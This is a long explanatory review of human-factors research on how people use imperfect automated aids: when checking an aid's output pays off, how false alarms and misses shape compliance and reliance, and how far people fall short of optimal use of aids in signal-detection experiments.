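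Their omission errors are easier to defend. A gauge event lasted ten seconds, so a student had to scan the display at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times in the session, to be sure of noticing every event. Without an aid, a student would have found 100 events in those 400 scans, or one in every four scans. With the aid, the student would have found only six events that it had not already announced, or one in about 67 scans. The aid made each scan much less valuable, so it was reasonable to scan somewhat less. This calculation assumes that events on the map lasted as long as those on the gauges and that one glance covered the whole display.

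### An aid that gets worse

So far, the rule for checking counts only the error that a check might catch now. A check also gives information about the aid's reliability, which matters if that reliability can change.

Suppose an error wastes 20 minutes. If the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time, a 30-second check isn't worthwhile. Then a software update raises the error rate to 10 percent. A check would now save 108 seconds on average, so the user should check every output. If she never checks and the errors have no visible consequences, she won't find out that the error rate has risen. Over the next 1,000 outputs, she will lose nearly 22 hours compared with someone who checks every output.

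She could avoid this by checking one output in 20 at random, which would take an average of 1.5 seconds per output. Before the update she would find an error about once in every 1,100 outputs, and afterwards about once in every 220. She would still accept around 20 errors before finding the first one. But occasional checks can be worthwhile even when no single check justifies the time it takes.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates AI users who learn more about the AI's quality from outputs they check than from outputs they don't. Unchecked use also makes them too optimistic. Both effects are plausible, but they are assumptions of the model rather than findings about people.

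People can draw the same false comfort from an uneventful experience when no automation is involved. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, England, where a team of railway workers had walked back from a site while trains were still running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed it would be safe to do it again after lunch.

This problem is more serious when errors can go unnoticed. In the life-support task, the red warning light showed even students who hadn't checked a diagnosis that it was wrong, but a wrong reading of a scan may stay hidden for years.

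### What can a first failure show?

Many experiments give people only correct advice until one final, wrong output. Manzey and colleagues, for example, gave students 18 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. After those 18, someone who started with no idea how reliable the aid was should have put the chance that the next diagnosis was wrong at 1 in 20. If a check takes 30 seconds and catches 90 percent of errors, it would then save time on average only if a missed error wasted more than about 11 minutes.

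An experimenter who looks only at the final case sees the error that resulted from not checking, but not the time saved on the previous 18 cases. Singling out that case relies on hindsight, because the participant had no way to know it was different. Missing the first failure therefore can't show by itself that the participant's policy was bad.

It also gives only one result for each person. If 43 percent of participants follow the wrong output, perhaps those participants never check and the others always do, or perhaps everyone usually checks and 43 percent happened not to this time. These possibilities need different remedies.

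First-failure experiments are still useful because real equipment may work for years before it fails, and a design with frequent failures would misrepresent this. If researchers also record checks from the beginning, they can compare people's monitoring with a standard before anything goes wrong, which is the comparison Moray and Inagaki asked for.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, according to these records, some students made the mistake even though they had opened every reading they needed. The effort of checking can't justify their mistake, because they had already made that effort.

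### Monitoring an aid that almost never fails

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that for important decisions, a human monitor is least useful when an automated system is mostly reliable but not nearly perfect. People stay alert with a poor system because they expect it to fail. With a mostly reliable one, they stop paying attention and miss its remaining errors. Once a system is nearly perfect, their inattention hardly matters. With some exceptions, Zerilli and colleagues therefore recommend against using mostly reliable systems for high-stakes decisions unless the systems are significantly better than people. When a system doesn't meet that standard, designers can automate only the parts of a job that a machine does extremely well and leave the person with real work to do.

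The chance that a check reveals an error falls as the aid improves. Zerilli and colleagues quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that even highly motivated people can't watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Suppose an aid is wrong one time in 1,000 and a check takes 30 seconds. If the monitor's attention has faded so much that checking reveals only 10 percent of the aid's errors, a check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 83 hours, compared with about nine hours if checking reveals 90 percent. A monitor whose attention has faded this much may add very little safety.

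The argument is less convincing when Zerilli and colleagues treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same threshold. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. The software was still wrong a quarter of the time, so a lawyer who knew something relevant that it did not could have improved on its predictions.

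Whether it is rational to leave an aid unchecked depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the error rate. Zerilli and colleagues describe a system that New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to introduce in 2018. It could accept simple claims but not decline any, and staff would handle the rest. A mistake by the system could therefore lead the agency to pay a claim wrongly, but not to refuse an injured person. This makes the system much safer to leave unchecked than one with the same error rate that could also decline claims.

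### Who pays for the check and who pays for the error

All these calculations assume that one person bears both the effort of checking and the harm from errors, but often the user does the checking and someone else suffers from the error. Suppose a radiologist uses the aid that is wrong 2 percent of the time. A missed error would be as bad as losing 10 minutes for her, in embarrassment and paperwork, and as bad as losing 10 hours for the patient. The 30-second check is not worthwhile for her alone, because her loss is below the 28-minute threshold. If the patient's loss counts too, each check saves about 11 minutes on average.

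*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a formal model of AI advice to argue that if working out an answer takes effort, a person may rationally accept the AI's answer even when she is more accurate than the AI. Suppose she would be right 95 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and an error would lose her 20 minutes. Her greater accuracy would save her one minute on average, so she will accept the AI's answer if working out her own takes three minutes. The paper proposes paying people a bonus for independent decisions to bring their interests closer to those of the people they decide for.

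Checking an aid takes effort, and overruling it can also carry personal risk. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools to protect themselves had a reason to follow the tools even where checking was easy, because they could face worse consequences for wrongly overruling a tool than for wrongly following it.

An organisation can't simply require its staff to check everything. If a radiologist works fixed hours, 30 seconds spent checking one scan is 30 seconds less for another patient. The hospital has to compare the errors that a check would catch with what else she could do in that time. It may reasonably decide to leave some outputs unchecked, but patients have an interest in how it makes that decision, especially if it counts the hours saved more carefully than the errors missed.

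The gap between the harm an error does to the operator and the harm it does to others is narrower for a pilot, who is on board the aircraft when she shuts down the wrong engine. It was probably very wide for Skitka's students, who lost little by pressing the wrong button. They may have been rational not to look at the gauges, even though this made them worse at the task.

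## How do false alarms and missed events change the way people use an aid?

Whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and its warnings may be much less trustworthy than its silence, or the reverse. When an alarm catches every engine failure but also gives many false alarms, a pilot should doubt its warnings but can safely ignore the gauges while it is silent. When an alarm never gives a false alarm but misses many failures, she should believe every warning and keep watching the gauges between warnings.

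### Compliance with a warning and reliance on silence

*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that people may trust a warning system in two separate ways, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed the idea. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions while it is silent. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply if they leave the building when it goes off, and they rely on it if they stay inside when it doesn't.

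Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that a rational user's compliance should depend only on how likely a fault is when the alarm sounds, and her reliance only on how likely it is that all is well when the alarm is silent. If an alarm misses half of all faults but never gives a false alarm, she should still respond to it at once, because the faults it misses occur when it is silent.

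This assumes that she knows both probabilities. If she is still learning about the alarm, false alarms may also affect how much she should trust its silence, depending on their cause. If the manufacturer set the alarm to respond to weaker evidence, it misses fewer failures, so she should trust its silence more. But if the false alarms come from a bad sensor, the alarm may also miss more failures, which is a reason to trust its silence less.

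### One sensitivity, four thresholds

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, designed four alarms with almost the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.32) but different thresholds. The table shows how each would perform over 10,000 occasions if engines failed on 200 of them.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms | Missed failures | Chance of a failure when the alarm sounds | Chance of a failure when it is silent |
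|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 1,470 | 18 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 10% | 980 | 30 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 5% | 490 | 50 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 67% | 3% | 294 | 66 | 31% | 0.7% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest avoids 1,176 false alarms but misses 48 more failures, or about one for every 25 false alarms avoided. People should respond differently to the four alarms, because they have the most reason to doubt the alarm in the top row when it sounds and the most reason to trust it when it is silent. A designer therefore can't choose between these two thresholds just by asking whether a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

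### Two aids that were right 60 percent of the time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people adjust in this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The screen showed an ideal value and a margin, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and the student had to press a key when the needle left that range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a failure occurred in half of them.

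One group of students had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid signaled only 8 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 48 of the 80 trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
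|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The report's text gives the tracking errors for no aid and the perfect aid the other way round, probably by mistake, since it also says that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking.

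Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as a rational user would. They responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. When it was silent, they watched the gauge and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. They did worse at tracking than students with the perfect aid, as one would expect if they were dividing their attention.

Only 56 percent of the false-alarm-prone aid's warnings were true, so students had good reason to check the gauge before responding. They took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and still accepted about a third of the false ones. This aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent, but their tracking error in those periods was about two and a half times as large as with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms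 reduced both compliance with the aid's alarms and reliance on its silence, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

The researchers also concluded that false alarms are worse overall than misses. The gauge results support this, since students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less well than students with no aid. The tracking results are less clear, because the difference between the two imperfect aids could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also excluded one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking, which made that aid look better.

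### Are compliance and reliance independent?

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid may have looked at the gauge during silence to prepare for the next alert rather than out of distrust. Alerts came in 72 of the 80 trials, and the acceptable range changed every time, so a student who worked out the range in advance could judge the next doubtful warning more quickly.

Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students took longer than the others to respond to alarms. That isn't a strong objection, because the other aids' warnings were always true and needed no checking. These students might have been even slower without preparation. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that frequent alerts may have been distracting, or that false alarms may have damaged trust in the aid as a whole because they are easier to notice than misses.

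Earlier studies had suggested the same. In a simulation by Dixon and Wickens, pilots guided a drone past waypoints, searched for targets and monitored four gauges. More misses by the aid affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the evidence for this was weak. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes during a similar task and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from other work.

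The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoids most of the problems with noticeability and preparation. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Two seconds before each grid appeared, a red cue indicated that it contained a 3 or a green cue indicated that it didn't. The students learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted a student's criterion from its level in trials without cues.

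In two of the groups, green cues were right 90 percent of the time, so both groups should have given them the same weight. Students relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95 percent of the time, but gave them no measurable weight when red cues were right only 75 percent of the time. In the other two groups, the accuracy of green cues varied between 75 and 95 percent, with no detectable effect on how students responded to red cues.

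This experiment is better evidence that false alarms reduce reliance, because both cues were equally visible and the students had no gauge to study in advance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them reluctant to depend on the aid's silence. The evidence that misses leave compliance unchanged is weaker, because each group had only about 15 students, which could have been too few to detect a modest effect.

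In 2009, Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid whose accuracy ranged from 55 to 100 percent. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. Together, the experiments suggest that compliance and reliance are distinct but not independent, since false alarms reduce both and misses mainly reduce reliance.

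### Equally noticeable errors in a drone task

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in a simulated drone task. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani, one of the researchers, one version of the aid was always right and three were right 70 percent of the time. The errors were mostly false alarms in one of these three and mostly misses in another, while the third had no stated bias toward either error.

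False alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one. Trust ratings would therefore not have shown which aid a participant was using, even though the two aids called for different precautions. According to Yamani, trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

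The results show that each kind of error has a stronger effect on the matching behaviour, even when people notice both kinds equally. They don't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance, because that requires a comparison with the perfect aid rather than the miss-prone one.

The measure of compliance may also exaggerate the difference between aids. Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid's warnings. Someone who ignored the aid and always judged correctly would agree with every warning from Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid but only 56 percent of those from their false-alarm-prone aid. Agreement can therefore differ between two aids even when neither influences the person. Response times and shifts in a person's criterion are less affected by this problem.

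### When is it right to ignore an alarm?

The *cry wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or not at all, after many false ones. Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and what a response involves.

The alarm with the lowest threshold in the earlier table is right 11 percent of the time when it sounds. If the pilot needs five seconds to look at a gauge after each warning, she will spend about 45 seconds looking for every real failure she finds. Ignoring the alarm would be foolish, but if she shut down the engine after every warning without looking, she would shut down eight working engines for each failed one. Shutting down without looking makes sense only if she has no time to look and a missed failure is more than about eight times as bad as a needless shutdown.

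A low predictive value is therefore usually a reason to check an alarm rather than ignore it. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have checked, since they responded slowly but still reported 93 percent of the failures it announced. Dixon and colleagues count the delay as reduced compliance, but it was largely the correct response because nearly half of the warnings were false.

If a pilot has no evidence besides the alarm and the stakes are always the same, she should respond either to every warning or to none. Ignoring them all is right when even a check isn't worth the effort. Suppose instead that she responds to a random one in nine because only one warning in nine is true. She will miss eight out of nine of the failures that the alarm signals, and most of the warnings she answers will be false. Choosing among warnings makes sense only if something else, such as a vibration,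 helps her tell which are more likely to be true.

Ignoring an alarm can also become a mistake when conditions change. If the aircraft flies through volcanic ash and engine failures become ten times more common, the same alarm will be right 60 percent of the times it sounds. A pilot who learned to ignore it on ordinary flights would make a serious mistake by continuing to ignore it in the ash.

People can also make the opposite error and respond to warnings they should ignore. In his 2001 experiment, Meyer gave students a warning light while they judged visual signals in a task that resembled running a production plant. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

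### Do people respond to accuracy or to the number of alarms?

Zuniga and colleagues concluded that people may pay more attention to how often an alarm sounds than to how often it is right. They gave each of 60 students one of four alarms in a simulated mining task. Students earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving drill. They could also open a hidden window and press a key, which earned 100 minerals if a cart had turned red but lost 50 if it was blue. A tone signalled that the cart was red, but it was not always correct.

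Students checked the cart after a tone more often when their alarm sounded more often. A higher false alarm rate did not make them respond more slowly or ignore more tones. A higher miss rate also did not lead them to check more often without a tone.

However, students in every group answered about 97 percent of the tones, so more tones meant more checks. The increase in checks therefore doesn't show that students were keeping track of the alarm rate. They also had little reason to be selective. If opening the window took two seconds, they gave up six minerals for a chance of gaining 100, so answering was worthwhile if the tone had more than a 6 percent chance of being right. In all four groups, more than half of the tones were right.

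The lack of response to misses is more surprising, because students whose alarm missed a third of the ready carts had more to gain from checking unprompted than those whose alarm missed 9 percent. But they were not notified when the alarm missed a cart. Zuniga and colleagues also built a computer model that learned only from the rewards for finding a ready cart, and it checked after tones about as often as the students did. So people may behave this way without forming an opinion of the alarm's accuracy.

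### Wrong advice and missing advice

Most of these experiments exposed people to many errors, so they show how people adapt to an aid they know is imperfect. In a 2015 process-control experiment, Wickens and colleagues instead studied the first error people encountered. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Separate groups experienced the two failures, and a control group worked without the aid throughout.

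Correct advice had made diagnosis faster and more accurate and had reduced workload, but both failures worsened all three. Wickens and colleagues interpret the slower and somewhat less accurate diagnoses when advice was missing as a sign of complacency. They recommend that an aid indicate when its advice is less certain.

The greater harm from wrong advice resembles the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses, since false alarms and wrong advice are both incorrect messages, but the harm arises in opposite ways. Repeated false alarms teach people to doubt an aid, and they may then waste effort checking it even when it is silent. The first piece of wrong advice does harm because people have learned to trust the aid and don't check its advice enough.

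Missing advice also differs from a missed event. People who expect a diagnosis and don't get one can presumably see that they must work it out themselves. An alarm that misses an engine failure stays silent, as it would on a normal flight, so the pilot has no such prompt. The 2015 experiment therefore gives designers a good reason to let an aid withhold doubtful advice if the user can see it has done so, but it does not show that they can safely raise an alarm's threshold.

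## How close do people come to the best possible use of an aid?

In the worked example of the pilot and the vibration, her own judgement is right 84 percent of the time and the alarm is right 93.3 percent of the time. If she used both in the best possible way, she would be right 94.9 percent of the time. In 2017 Bartlett and McCarley gave people nearly the same problem, with colored dots instead of engines. Their participants were right about 90 percent of the time, so the aid helped them, but they would have done better by copying its answers.

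### Blue dots, orange dots and an aid

Participants imagined being geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of about 65,000 orange and blue pixels. In a mostly orange image, each pixel had a 52 percent chance of being orange, and in a mostly blue image, each had a 52 percent chance of being blue. Participants pressed one key for orange and another for blue, and could look for as long as they liked.

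Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, which showed its answer for one second before the image appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 percent of the time and that they could disagree with it. Participants also practised with it on 50 images and learned after each one whether they had been right. They therefore had a good idea of how reliable the aid was, unlike most users of real equipment.

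In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the third experiment, participants also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one. In the table, a hit means calling an orange image orange, and a false alarm means calling a blue image orange.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
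| Participants | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Aid's report | Color and strength | Color only | Color and strength |
| Hit rate alone | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Hit rate with the aid | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| False alarm rate alone | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| False alarm rate with the aid | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Gain in d′ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The aid had a hit rate of about 93 percent and a false alarm rate of about 7 percent, and participants did worse on both measures in all three experiments. Laziness can't explain this, because copying the aid's every answer would have taken no effort and produced fewer errors than studying the images did.

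Participants may have felt that the experimenters did not want them to copy the aid, since the instructions also told them to use their own best judgement. They received a flat ten Australian dollars, so they lost no money by being wrong.

### Seven strategies

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with what seven strategies would have achieved. Three of these are the ideal use of a yes-or-no aid, the ideal weighting of two graded sources, and a version of the latter that gives both sources equal weight. The other four are simpler:

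- *Better source decides.* The person works out whether she or the aid is more accurate, and leaves every decision to that one.
- *Coin flip.* When she and the aid disagree, she picks one of the two answers at random.
- *Probability matching.* She defers to the aid as often as it is right, so she sides with a 93 percent reliable aid in 93 percent of disagreements, chosen at random. People often do something similar when they bet on chance events, although always betting on the likelier outcome would win more.
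- *Either source.* She answers "orange" if she or the aid thinks the image is orange.

The next table applies each strategy to the worked case, in which the person has a d′ of 2 and the aid a d′ of 3. The last column shows how far each strategy's predictions exceeded the d′ that participants achieved, averaged over the three experiments. Bartlett and McCarley based these predictions on how well each participant did alone.

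| Strategy | Accuracy in the worked case | d′ in the worked case | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of graded evidence | 96.4% | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting of graded evidence | 96.1% | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Ideal use of a yes-or-no aid | 94.9% | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Either source | 88.7% | 3.09 | 0.46 |
| Better source decides | 93.3% | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 92.7% | 2.90 | 0.11 |
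| Coin flip | 88.7% | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The either-source strategy has a high d′ but a low accuracy. It catches nearly all orange images but also produces many false alarms, and d′ does not measure that kind of imbalance.

Probability matching predicted people's performance most closely, and its error of 0.11 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it as a rule of thumb to predict how well a person will do with an aid, given the person's d′ and the aid's. The close fit does not show that people were matching probabilities.

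### The right score by another route

Probability matching, in which a person defers to the aid in 93 percent of disagreements, predicts a strong lean toward the aid's answers. Bartlett and McCarley measured this lean by estimating each person's criterion separately for images that the aid called orange and images that it called blue. Participants did lean toward the aid's answers, but much less than probability matching predicted and somewhat less than coin flipping predicted. The either-source strategy wrongly implies that people never overrule an aid that answers "orange" and are never influenced by one that answers "blue". None of the strategies fitted both the participants' accuracy and their lean.

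The best remaining candidate is the contingent criterion model with badly chosen criteria. An ideal user in the experiment would have shifted the criterion by 1.19 standard deviations in favor of the aid's answer. Participants shifted theirs about half as far, by 0.54 when the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 when it answered "blue". Shifts of that size would have been ideal if the aid had been right about 78 percent of the time. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this strategy *sluggish*.

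In the worked case, a sluggish user can be as accurate as someone who probability matches, without using that strategy. Suppose the pilot moves her criterion by only 0.57 standard deviations instead of the ideal 1.32. In 1,000 cases, her results would change as follows.

| | Ideal pilot | Sluggish pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the alarm when it is wrong | 42 | 22 |
| Overrules the alarm when it is right | 9 | 54 |
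| Total errors | 51 | 77 |

The sluggish pilot is right 92.3 percent of the time, close to the 92.7 percent for probability matching. But when her unaided judgement would differ from the alarm, she follows the alarm only about half the time, as often as the coin flipper does. She is right nearly four percentage points more often than the coin flipper because she overrules the alarm only when the vibration clearly supports her own judgement.

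She also makes half as many commission errors as the ideal pilot, but 26 more errors in total.

Bartlett and McCarley could not rule out another account, in which each person defers to the aid at random but at their own rate. They scored both accounts on how well they fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity, and the scores were nearly the same (2,375 for the criterion account and 2,374 for random deference, where lower is better). They prefer the criterion account because random deference fitted best when people's rates were spread evenly from never to always deferring, which they find implausible.

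This reason is weak because people may really differ that much. The students in Skitka's flight task ranged from following none of the wrong directives to following all of them. A better test, which Bartlett and McCarley also propose, would vary how clear the images are. People who shift a criterion should overrule the aid more readily when the image is clear, whereas people who defer at random should defer equally often however clear the image is.

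### Ratings that made no difference

The gain in d′ was no larger with the aid's strength ratings (0.48, in the first experiment) than without them (0.55, in the second). The ratings should have helped a great deal, because a rating near zero meant the aid was close to guessing, while a rating of 2 or more meant it was almost certainly right.

Participants did not know the statistics behind the ratings, but Bartlett and McCarley doubt that the difficulty of finding the right weights explains the result, because equal weights would have done almost as well as ideal ones. Averaging two kinds of evidence mentally is also hard, but they mention a much simpler rule of deferring to the aid when its rating is high and otherwise deciding for oneself. In the worked case, a person who trusted her own eyes whenever the rating was below 0.5 and otherwise copied the aid would be right 95.6 percent of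 the time. That is better than the best possible use of an aid without ratings, and she would need to judge only about one image in seven herself.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the ratings to save the effort of taking them in and remembering them. The format of the aid's output does not seem to be the obstacle. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) reports three further experiments in which the aid gave raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or descriptions in words, and aided performance remained highly inefficient with all of them.

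This suggests that reporting an aid's uncertainty may not be enough for people to know when to doubt it. But each participant used the aid for well under an hour, and someone who worked with the same ratings for months might learn what a low rating meant.

### Better aids, less efficient use

Someone who gives an aid too little weight loses little if the aid is poor and a lot if it is good. The next table shows how much the pilot with a d′ of 2 would lose by ignoring aids of different quality.

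| Aid's accuracy | Best accuracy with the aid | Percentage points lost by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% | 0.5 |
| 85% | 90.7% | 6.5 |
| 96% | 96.6% | 12.5 |

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent accurate. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's performance. Yet people came close to the best possible use of the 60 percent aid, and used the more accurate ones very inefficiently. The best policy with an aid that is barely better than guessing is to almost ignore it, so a general tendency to underuse aids brought people close to that policy without any special skill.

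*Leaving money on the table* extended this work by also testing the effect of task difficulty. Its 127 participants did a similar detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Every group fell short of the ideal, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper concludes that people fail to depend more on an aid when it gets better or when they need it more.

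This failure reduces accuracy most when the task is hard. Suppose three users have the same 93.3 percent accurate alarm and all move their criterion by 0.57 standard deviations. The user whose d′ is 3 falls 0.4 percentage points short of her best possible accuracy, and the user whose d′ is 2 falls about 2.5 points short. The user whose d′ is 1 falls about 10 points short because she overrules an excellent alarm on the basis of very weak evidence.

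In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants did worse than those who judged colored dots, even though the task was more natural. They searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip strategy, the least efficient of those considered. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain participants could be about the target, and how common knives were, and the results were similar each time.

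In another simulated baggage task in Bartlett's thesis, the aid was right 95 percent of the time, and its false alarms harmed performance no more than its misses did. The greater harm from false alarms in earlier experiments may therefore depend on the aid's reliability or on the task.

These experiments mostly treat the person's evidence and the aid's as independent. In a 2022 experiment with a numerical detection task, people used the aid about as efficiently whether or not their observations were correlated with the aid's.

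These studies consistently show that people underuse good aids in this kind of task, but nearly all of them come from one group of researchers and tested volunteers who had little at stake. They are weaker evidence about experts who have used the same aid for years.

### A race between two answers

Signal detection theory describes which answer people give, but not how long they take or how the advice enters the decision. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that covers both. In this model, evidence for each possible answer builds up separately and at a different speed, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first.

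In this race, advice could speed up the total for the answer it recommends, which the researchers call *excitation*, or slow down the total for the competing answer, which they call *inhibition*. It could also lead the person to change how much evidence she requires.

Invented numbers can illustrate how excitation and inhibition differ. Suppose a person chooses the first answer to reach 100 units of evidence. At average speeds, the correct answer gains 50 units a second and takes 2 seconds, while the wrong one gains 35 and would take about 2.9. The correct answer usually wins, but the speeds vary from one decision to the next, so the wrong answer sometimes gets there first.

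If correct advice slows the wrong answer to 25 units a second, the wrong answer takes 4 seconds and wins less often, while the correct answer still takes 2 seconds. If wrong advice slows the correct answer to 40 units a second, that answer takes 2.5 seconds and loses more often. So if advice works by inhibition, correct advice should make people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice should make them less accurate and slower. If it works by excitation, people should give the recommended answer faster, and if the excitation is strong enough, they may give that answer without looking at any other evidence.

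Strickland and colleagues tested the model in a simulated air traffic control task. Twenty-four people watched pairs of moving aircraft and had eight seconds to judge whether each pair would pass too close together. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. The table compares decisions made with the aid to matched decisions made without it. The times are for correct answers.

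| | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy without it | Time with the aid | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Inhibition predicts this pattern. When the researchers fitted the model to the data, they found strong inhibition, weak excitation and little change in thresholds. They suggest that inhibition suits an imperfect aid because it makes correct advice useful but cannot produce an answer by itself, so the person still has to gather some evidence for the answer she gives.

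People who gained more accuracy from correct advice also lost more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. Whatever helped them use correct advice seems also to have made them more susceptible to wrong advice. Their ratings of trust in the aid did not correlate significantly with the gain or the loss.

Judged by accuracy, these people used the aid too little. Their overall accuracy with the aid, weighted by how often the aid was right, was 91.9 percent, slightly better than the aid's 90 percent and their own 89 percent without it. If their errors were independent of the aid's, the best possible accuracy was about 94.8 percent. To reach it, they would have had to follow the aid more often, including when it was wrong.

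The researchers paid participants by a different standard, under which they gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for wrongly rejecting the aid's advice, and lost nine for wrongly accepting it. By this standard, participants overused the aid, earning about 62 points per 100 decisions at the accuracies in the table. They would have earned about 69 if they had ignored the aid and done as well as they did without it, and about 71 if they had made the best use of it.

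The participants knew that accepting wrong advice would be penalised substantially more than rejecting correct advice, but they did not know the exact penalties, so the result does not show that they were irrational. It does show that the same behaviour can be misuse or disuse, depending on the penalty for each mistake. Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment penalised both mistakes equally, so unequal penalties cannot justify its participants' underuse of the aid.

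The results may also depend on the aid being about as good as the person. Strickland and colleagues note that people who know the aid is better than they are may rely more on excitation, and might even answer based on the aid alone.

### How much people rely and when

People can fall short of the ideal by relying on the aid too much or too little, or by relying on it on the wrong occasions, and the shortfall alone doesn't show which. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses by comparing a person's results with three reference points.

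The *rational baseline* is what a rational decision maker would achieve if she had to follow either the person's judgement or the AI's in every case. The *rational benchmark* is what she would achieve if she could choose case by case, using all the information available. The difference between them is the most that combining the two judgements can add. In the worked case, the baseline is 93.3 percent, which the alarm achieves alone, and the benchmark is 94.9 percent. Teamwork can therefore add at most 1.6 percentage points, but it can lose much more if done badly.

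The remaining reference point is the best score a rational decision maker could get if she had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person does. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and the discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score. The table gives both losses in percentage points for the worked case.

| | Sides with the alarm in disagreements | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
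|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pilot | 83% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the alarm | 100% | 93.3% | 1.6 | 0 |
| Sluggish pilot | 52% | 92.3% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Coin flipper | 50% | 88.7% | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The sluggish pilot overrules the alarm too often, but she has no discrimination loss because she does so exactly when her own evidence is strongest. The coin flipper overrules it about as often, which also hurts her performance, but choosing the occasions at random hurts it more. The two accounts of the dot experiments that Bartlett and McCarley could not tell apart therefore imply that people made different mistakes. If people were shifting a criterion, they chose well when to overrule the aid and needed only to defer more often. If they were deferring at random, they were also failing to use what they had seen.

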